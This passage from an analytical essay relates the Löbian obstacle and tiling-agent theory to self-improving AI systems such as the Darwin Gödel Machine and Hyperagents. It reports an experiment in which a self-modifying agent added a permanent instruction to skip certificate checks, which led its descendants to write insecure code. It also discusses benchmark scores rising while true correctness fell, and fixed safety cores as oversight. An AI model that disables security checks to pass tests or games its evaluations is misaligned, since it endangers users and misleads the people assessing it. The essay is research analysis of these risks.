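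Demski and colleagues illustrate what they want instead with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands heads, and gives $100 on tails if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega bases its prediction on what the agent would do after seeing these particular tosses, and they suggest that the chance of heads is p, then a policy of paying is worth −10p + 100(1 − p) dollars, so the agent should pay when p is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses and always pay, as it would with a fair coin. With a good prior, UDT 1.1 gets both cases right, because it relies on the evidence exactly when Omega does. A bounded agent should treat the results of its own calculations in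 the same way, but Demski and colleagues do not yet know what should count as an "observation" when an agent learns something by thinking longer.

Even an unbounded agent needs someone to supply the prior. According to *Coherent Care*, updateless decision theory (UDT) defines an optimal way of deciding for each suitable problem, but no single way that is optimal for all of them. Older competing theories don't need a prior because they use the agent's current beliefs.

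### Rewrites that name an action

The theorem also has little bearing on self-improvement, because a rewrite in this model can only set the agent's action in a particular situation. In the 2013 paper, by contrast, the parent agent had no way to specify its successor's actions.

The discussion under *Probabilistic Tiling Preliminary Attempt* explains why this matters. Leaving a choice to a program whose action an agent cannot predict may be worth more than any particular action. Suppose one of two boxes contains $100 and a new program can work out which one. An agent that cannot work it out expects $50 from opening either box, but $100 from installing the program and letting it choose. A well-designed agent should install it. The third theorem compares the agent's own later choice only with rewrites such as "open the left box", so it does not show whether the agent would install the program,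 or whether the program would in turn keep the agent's design.

Demski and colleagues call their limits on self-modification severe and expect that others can relax them considerably. They think some limits will remain for agents that learn from experience, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

The model also assumes that rewrites form a separate class of actions and always work. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026), Demski describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, that drops both assumptions. In that paper, any action may disrupt the agent's later calculations, and the agent estimates the probability that it will. This fits the naturalistic principle better, since an agent can disrupt its calculations by walking into a river and damaging its processor, not only by editing its code. Demski called the paper an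 incremental improvement. According to his 2025 writing notes, it grew out of Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that communication between instances of a UDT agent might improve the theorems.

### Allowing for an error

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) weakens the assumption that troubled Demski and colleagues. The note's author is probably Eduard Kapelko, since it appeared on the website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who also lists *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) there.

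The weaker assumption lets the agent undervalue its later choice by up to some amount ε. Line 3 of the argument becomes

the highest V(a, b) ≤ the highest V(a, J) + ε.

The other four lines are unchanged. They contain only exact equalities and one comparison that holds by definition, so they don't increase ε. Therefore V(m) exceeds the value of the best ordinary entry by at most ε. Setting ε = 0 gives the 2025 theorem. The agent that was 80% sure of entering 6 valued its open choice at 8 when the best pair was worth 10, so its ε is 2, and it prefers the rewrite by exactly 2.

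This first theorem is correct, but it does not show that ε is ever small. The rest of the note is meant to show that ε shrinks for an agent that faces the same decision every day and learns from the results. In this version, the agent may also be wrong about which action its rule selects, which adds errors in lines 4 and 5. The proof that the agent's preference for rewriting approaches zero on average needs one of three further conditions.

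One possibility is to assume that the chance of each first action does not depend on the second action, and that some first action is best whatever the second is. The registers violate this, since 2 is the better first number before 6 and 3 is better before 5. Another possibility is to drop the independence and require only that the first action the agent actually takes be best whatever the second is. The registers also violate this, and even where it holds, the agent may settle into a pattern that is worse than the best one available. The remaining option is for the agent to commit to trying every combination infinitely often, but more and more rarely. It would then have to enter 3 and 5, and even 2 and 5, from time to time forever. This is tolerable with registers, but not when a single wrong action does lasting damage. According to the note, an agent with only one decision to make cannot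 use this method either.

An average error that approaches zero is also a weak guarantee for self-modification. Suppose the agent overvalues a rewrite by 10 on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and values it correctly on all other days. After a million days, it has made this error seven times, and its average error is 0.00007. But if the rewrite is permanent, making the error once is enough for the agent to lose its original design.

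The note compares rewriting and not rewriting using the same day's estimates, so it avoids the question of whether the agent trusts the estimates it will make tomorrow. It leaves open what happens if a successor runs its own logical inductor, because the successor's estimates could then differ from the parent's. A1 and A0 would be in this situation whenever A1 builds a separate agent.

### Line 3, again

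None of these theorems conflicts with Löb's theorem, because the agent acts on expected values rather than proofs. But a maximizing parent still has to trust choices it cannot foresee. Line 3 of the 2013 argument was that whatever A0 proves to be good is good, and in the 2025 argument it is that whatever option the later agent selects as best is worth as much as the best option. Demski and colleagues assume this line, so much of the difficulty is now in the assumptions rather than the logic.

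The new assumption is easier to satisfy. An agent can satisfy it fully by foreseeing its later choice, a solution that was also available to A1. It can also satisfy the new line 3 approximately, which leaves it only a slight incentive to rewrite itself. The proof-based design doesn't allow this kind of approximation, because A1 must refuse to build A0 unless it has a proof that doing so is acceptable.

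Nobody has yet shown that a bounded agent can make ε small for an important decision it faces only once, or for a successor that reasons differently from itself. Demski has taken up the second problem, setting UDT aside to do so. *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from the research training program MATS, describes a project on when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents the progress of AI.

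## Self-improving AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Around the time of the 2013 paper, someone speaking for MIRI in an online discussion expected strongly self-modifying systems to be at least 15 years away. By 2025, language models could write code well enough to improve the programs that run them, and by 2026 they were helping to build their own successors. The best-known of these systems do not require a proof before they change.

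### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the self-rewriting but replaced the proofs with tests. They argue that in practice nobody can prove that a typical change to an AI system is beneficial. For example, a new testing tool that seems sure to help a coding agent can confuse it if the tool was designed for a different setup.

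The machine starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent may change this code, including its prompts, tools and working methods. It can't change the language model or the outer program that selects agents, tests them and stores them in an archive.

Each round has four steps.

1. The outer program picks an agent from the archive, usually one that scores well and has few descendants so far.
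2. The agent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The agent adds the feature to its code, which creates a new agent.
4. The outer program gives the new agent programming tasks, starting with ten. If the new agent still runs and can still edit code, it goes into the archive.

A new agent therefore doesn't have to be better than its parent. A low score only makes the outer program less likely to pick it later. In one run, the line of agents that led to the best one included two drops in score, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have cut this line short. (Schmidhuber's target theorem can allow such a drop, because it counts everything the rewrite leads to, but the machine would first have to prove that the drop was worthwhile.)

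After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test in which agents make changes to existing software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised it from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements also worked with other language models. The SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the original solved 19.0% of the tasks and the best new one solved 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, so its changes were useful beyond the benchmark it was developed on.

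In a comparison run, the original agent made all the modifications, and the gains soon leveled off. This suggests that the agents in the main run became better at modifying agents, not only at the test tasks.

The tests may be less reliable than these results suggest. During the search on Polyglot, the outer program tested agents on only 50 tasks. The best agent solved 38.0% of them, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The original agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%), so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy. The search had probably favored an agent that happened to suit them. Similarly, in the coin example from the 2013 paper, an estimate that was correct in general was too high for the chosen option.

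Some new agents also lost the ability to edit code, and the outer program discarded them. In another comparison run, which kept only the latest working agent, a bad change made later improvements harder. Broken agents did no damage outside the experiment because everything ran in an isolated environment with time limits. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behavior, but they warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, the resulting problems could grow from one generation to the next.

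### Changing the method of improvement

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), evaluates an agent by its whole "clade", meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent with a modest score can therefore rank highly if its descendants do well. Of these systems, this one comes closest to Schmidhuber's target theorem, which also counts later rewrites. But the machine estimates an agent's value from a sample of descendants, whereas A1 needs assurance about everything A0 might do.

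Another 2026 system, Hyperagents, goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine because it can edit its own improvement procedure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it with gains across several domains. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that shows a danger of this ability. Some of the test tasks used self-signed certificates, which normally fail the check a program uses to confirm that it has reached the right website. The part of Hyperagents that makes improvements responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip the check.

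Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks unrelated to the original problem. They still did so after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The instruction resembles the "barnacles" that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described, extra goals that a successor can pick up without violating the rule for approving it. Here the rule was a benchmark score, and the clean benchmark did not sufficiently reward removing the instruction.

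The measure of success can also change. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) write in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that agents in the Red Queen Gödel Machine develop together with the programs that evaluate them. Pu and colleagues point out that a higher score may then mean only that the system is measuring something else.

### Models that help build later models

AI companies improve their models on a much larger scale, but people take part at every stage. The main evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR study internal data for about 11 weeks and interview roughly 15 employees.

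METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

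Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of that acceleration to AI. Researchers who get more done with AI also need more computing power to test their ideas, so their company has good reason to buy more. Some of the speed-up would then come from running more experiments.

Individual researchers must have sped up more than the company's overall progress has. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that progress depends on both computing power for training and better algorithms. Doubling the pace of overall progress would therefore require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these two matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast (the squares of two and three). Anthropic's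 staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was as good as before and no more verbose. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

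In all these estimates, AI makes research faster but people still lead it, so the "parent" of a new Claude model is a company that includes people, earlier models and computers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

Such a parent can act on uncertain evidence, unlike A1, which could never act on an expectation, however well founded. Anthropic's safety policy, for instance, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which applies if the company either observes AI doubling the pace of progress or expects it to. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

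### The premises, one by one

The Löbian obstacle depends on six premises about the agents. They fit these systems to different degrees.

1. *One fixed theory, shared by both agents.* This fails. A language model does not derive its conclusions from a fixed list of axioms, so no theory T determines what it may conclude. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a loose counterpart, since all its agents use the same language model and are likely to share its blind spots. A new model at Anthropic does not have even this in common with its predecessor.
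2. *Action only on proof.* This fails too. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on test results, and companies also use human judgment.
3. *A goal stated as one sentence.* This holds in altered form. A benchmark takes the place of G, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine it stays the same in every generation. But G was the goal itself, whereas a benchmark measures only part of what the designers want.
4. *Good-enough success.* This also holds in altered form. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps any agent that still works and then favors those with higher scores. A company that replaces a model whenever a new one does better is meliorizing. Neither has to show that no better option exists.
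5. *Unforeseen actions.* This holds. Tests show what a new agent does on up to 200 tasks, which is more than A1 knows about A0. But nobody knows in advance what the agent will do on other tasks or how it will modify itself later.
6. *One rule for all actions.* This holds only in part. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine edit themselves with the same tools they use for other programming tasks, but a separate outer program decides which successors to keep. Hyperagents moves some of this machinery inside the system.

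These systems do not face the Löbian obstacle because they have no shared theory and no requirement of proof. They still have to infer that a successor is good from its having passed, much as line 3 of the 2013 argument infers that the action achieves G from A0's having a proof. But A1 rejects a successor that may be good, whereas a benchmark can approve one that skips security checks.

### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

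Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not predict that the obstacle would prevent anyone from building AI, and they did not offer their agent as a design, so the success of systems that rely on tests does not contradict their 2013 paper. But this does not explain why anyone should study an obstacle that these systems never encounter.

Fallenstein gave a reason in an online discussion around the time of the paper. Fallenstein imagined a software copy of a human brain trying to become far more intelligent, while keeping its values, through billions of mostly small changes to itself. The copy would check each change with careful but imperfect human reasoning. Fallenstein expected it to end up broken or with very different values, or to realize that it could not be confident enough and stop. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach the necessary confidence for most of the changes.

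If each of a billion changes has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of doing permanent harm, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. To keep the total risk below 1%, the chance per change must be no more than about one in 100 billion. Testing can hardly establish such a low rate, because it would take hundreds of billions of trials without a failure.

Fallenstein's main opponent was a graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification. The student pointed out that people predict their own and others' behavior fairly reliably without proofs. Even where proofs are necessary, an AI can choose changes that are easy to verify. For example, it could group the possible states of the world into finitely many classes and list every way the world might move from one class to another. Checking a change against this list is a routine calculation. The student also suggested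 requiring a proof of safety for every change, and objected to building a new branch of logic to rescue what seemed a naive strategy.

Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work began with the rule that every change needs a proof. The student trusted this rule because a change proved safe is safe, but an AI that follows the rule cannot reason the same way about its successor. The first AI also needs a general reason to trust the whole series of programs. It cannot check each one in detail, because it cannot understand the design of the millionth, which a far more intelligent AI will have built.

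The student's underlying complaint was that the argument was abstract, and that every concrete example the student could think of supported the opposite conclusion. Fallenstein conceded that no one could describe a realistic AI that runs into the obstacle, but said this was only because no one could yet describe any realistic general AI. Another participant proposed that a program could compare its offspring by running them in simulation, without proving anything about them.

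The Darwin Gödel Machine works roughly as that participant proposed, and it supports the student's view that a system can improve itself without solving the Löbian obstacle. But it is a weak test of Fallenstein's argument, because a run makes 80 changes, not billions, and the outer program can discard a bad agent and return to an earlier one. Fallenstein's argument applies where a single bad change, such as the instruction in Hyperagents to skip security checks, can do lasting harm or go unnoticed for many generations.

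### A core that never changes

A designer might protect a small core of the system from modification and let it judge all other changes. Zhang and colleagues mention that future systems might have an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and stop the rest.

An example from the earlier discussion shows what the core would have to do. An AI controls a robot arm in a box that contains baking ingredients, a puppy and a red button that kills the puppy. A safety module vetoes any action with a non-negligible risk of pressing the button. The AI may now rewrite its own code, and it proposes replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one that gives the same results. Would the module allow this?

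The new sorting routine poses little danger if the module can't change and still checks every later movement of the arm. The module can veto the rewritten planner's proposals one at a time, so it doesn't have to trust the planner. This is the untrusted-suggester arrangement again, and it avoids the Löbian obstacle.

The answer is different if a rewrite could remove or replace the module. The module would then have to approve all the new program's future actions at once. If the new program has a safety module that reasons the same way, the old module has to trust that reasoning, which brings back line 3.

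A fixed core therefore works as long as every important action goes through it. The objection to the split rule applies here too, because the robot arm might build a second robot without a safety module. The core would have to recognize that this is dangerous because of what the second robot would later do. The core's abilities also stay the same while the rest of the system improves. A proof checker can cope with this, since checking a proof does not require the intelligence needed to find it. But the system's work may become too advanced for a benchmark or a human reviewer to assess.

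The Darwin Gödel Machine's outer program is a fixed core of sorts. It checks new agents before they enter the archive, but it does not check everything they do afterwards.

### How recent theory treats the problem

Recent papers on recursive self-improvement mention the Gödel machine more often than Löb's theorem. The reasons they usually give for why current systems do not use proofs are that it is hard in practice to prove a change is beneficial, or that no program can decide in general whether a change is beneficial. The Löbian obstacle is a separate problem that would remain even if proofs were easy to find.

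*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies the second difficulty. In its model, an agent is any program, identified by a code number. A proposed update is another program, and a gate, which must always halt with an answer, decides whether to accept it. An agent's true quality may depend on everything it would ever do, so the model doesn't require quality to be computable. In the simplest case, an agent has quality 1 if it halts and prints 1 on input 0, and quality 0 otherwise.

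Moser and colleagues ask for a gate that accepts every improvement and nothing else. No such gate can exist, because of undecidability rather than Löb's theorem. Suppose one did exist and the current agent had quality 0. One could write an update that contains its own code, runs the gate on itself, and prints 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate would then have either accepted a useless update or rejected a real improvement.

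A gate can easily avoid bad updates if it may reject good ones, for instance by rejecting everything. A1's rule may likewise reject good updates, since it accepts only what T can prove. The Löbian obstacle is a problem because it rules out a successor the agent has special reason to want, one that reasons as the agent does. An agent can do without many other safe changes that have no proof, and Fallenstein stressed in the earlier discussion that their existence was not the trouble.

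The gate's task becomes possible if it runs each update for a limited time, considers a limited number of updates and looks for improvements in the resulting score. But Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises this score and lowers true quality. The first agent's gate would approve the whole chain. Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment with a similar result, in which the score used to accept updates rose as correctness by an outside measure declined.

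Zhang, Yuan and Zhang come closer to the 2013 premises. They construct programs that contain a full description of themselves and can simulate their own operation, and they prove that these programs are equivalent, in a certain sense, to Gödel machines. The Global Optimality Theorem therefore applies to these programs, which also have the same difficulty proving that a rewrite into another such program is worthwhile.

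Existing language models do not fit this construction, since it requires a system to have complete access to its own workings, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang found no evidence that any of them does. They also report that self-improvement without outside feedback tends to level off quickly. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year. However, people and experiments supply plenty of outside feedback at Anthropic.

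Pu and colleagues' definition of recursive self-improvement covers both kinds of system. It requires a system to improve the assumptions that guide how it learns and to revise the procedure that makes those improvements, though people may still approve the changes. Pu and colleagues note that a new improvement procedure can invalidate earlier checks, because those checks covered only the changes that the old procedure would have made. This is a practical version of the tiling problem, in which approval of a successor must also cover the successors it will build.

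### Proofs written by AI

AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of major theorems. This weakens the practical argument that proof-based self-modification would take too much expert work to find the proofs. A language model could write a proof for each proposed change, and a small, fixed program could check it, as in Amin's scheme.

Better provers do not remove the Löbian obstacle, because Löb's theorem concerns which proofs exist, regardless of who looks for them.

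Skill at proving mathematical conjectures, which are stated exactly, is not enough to prove that a new model will behave well. That proof would also need a formal definition of good behavior, a description of the model's surroundings and a way to connect both to the billions of numbers that make up the model. Proofs are more practical for parts of a system that have a clear specification, such as a sorting routine or the program that controls access to a network.

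As proofs become easier to produce, companies may start to require them for their most important changes. If companies let an AI system approve its own successors by requiring such proofs, and the successors use the same formal theory and approval rule, the system will meet the premises of the 2013 paper on the Löbian obstacle far more closely than any system does today.
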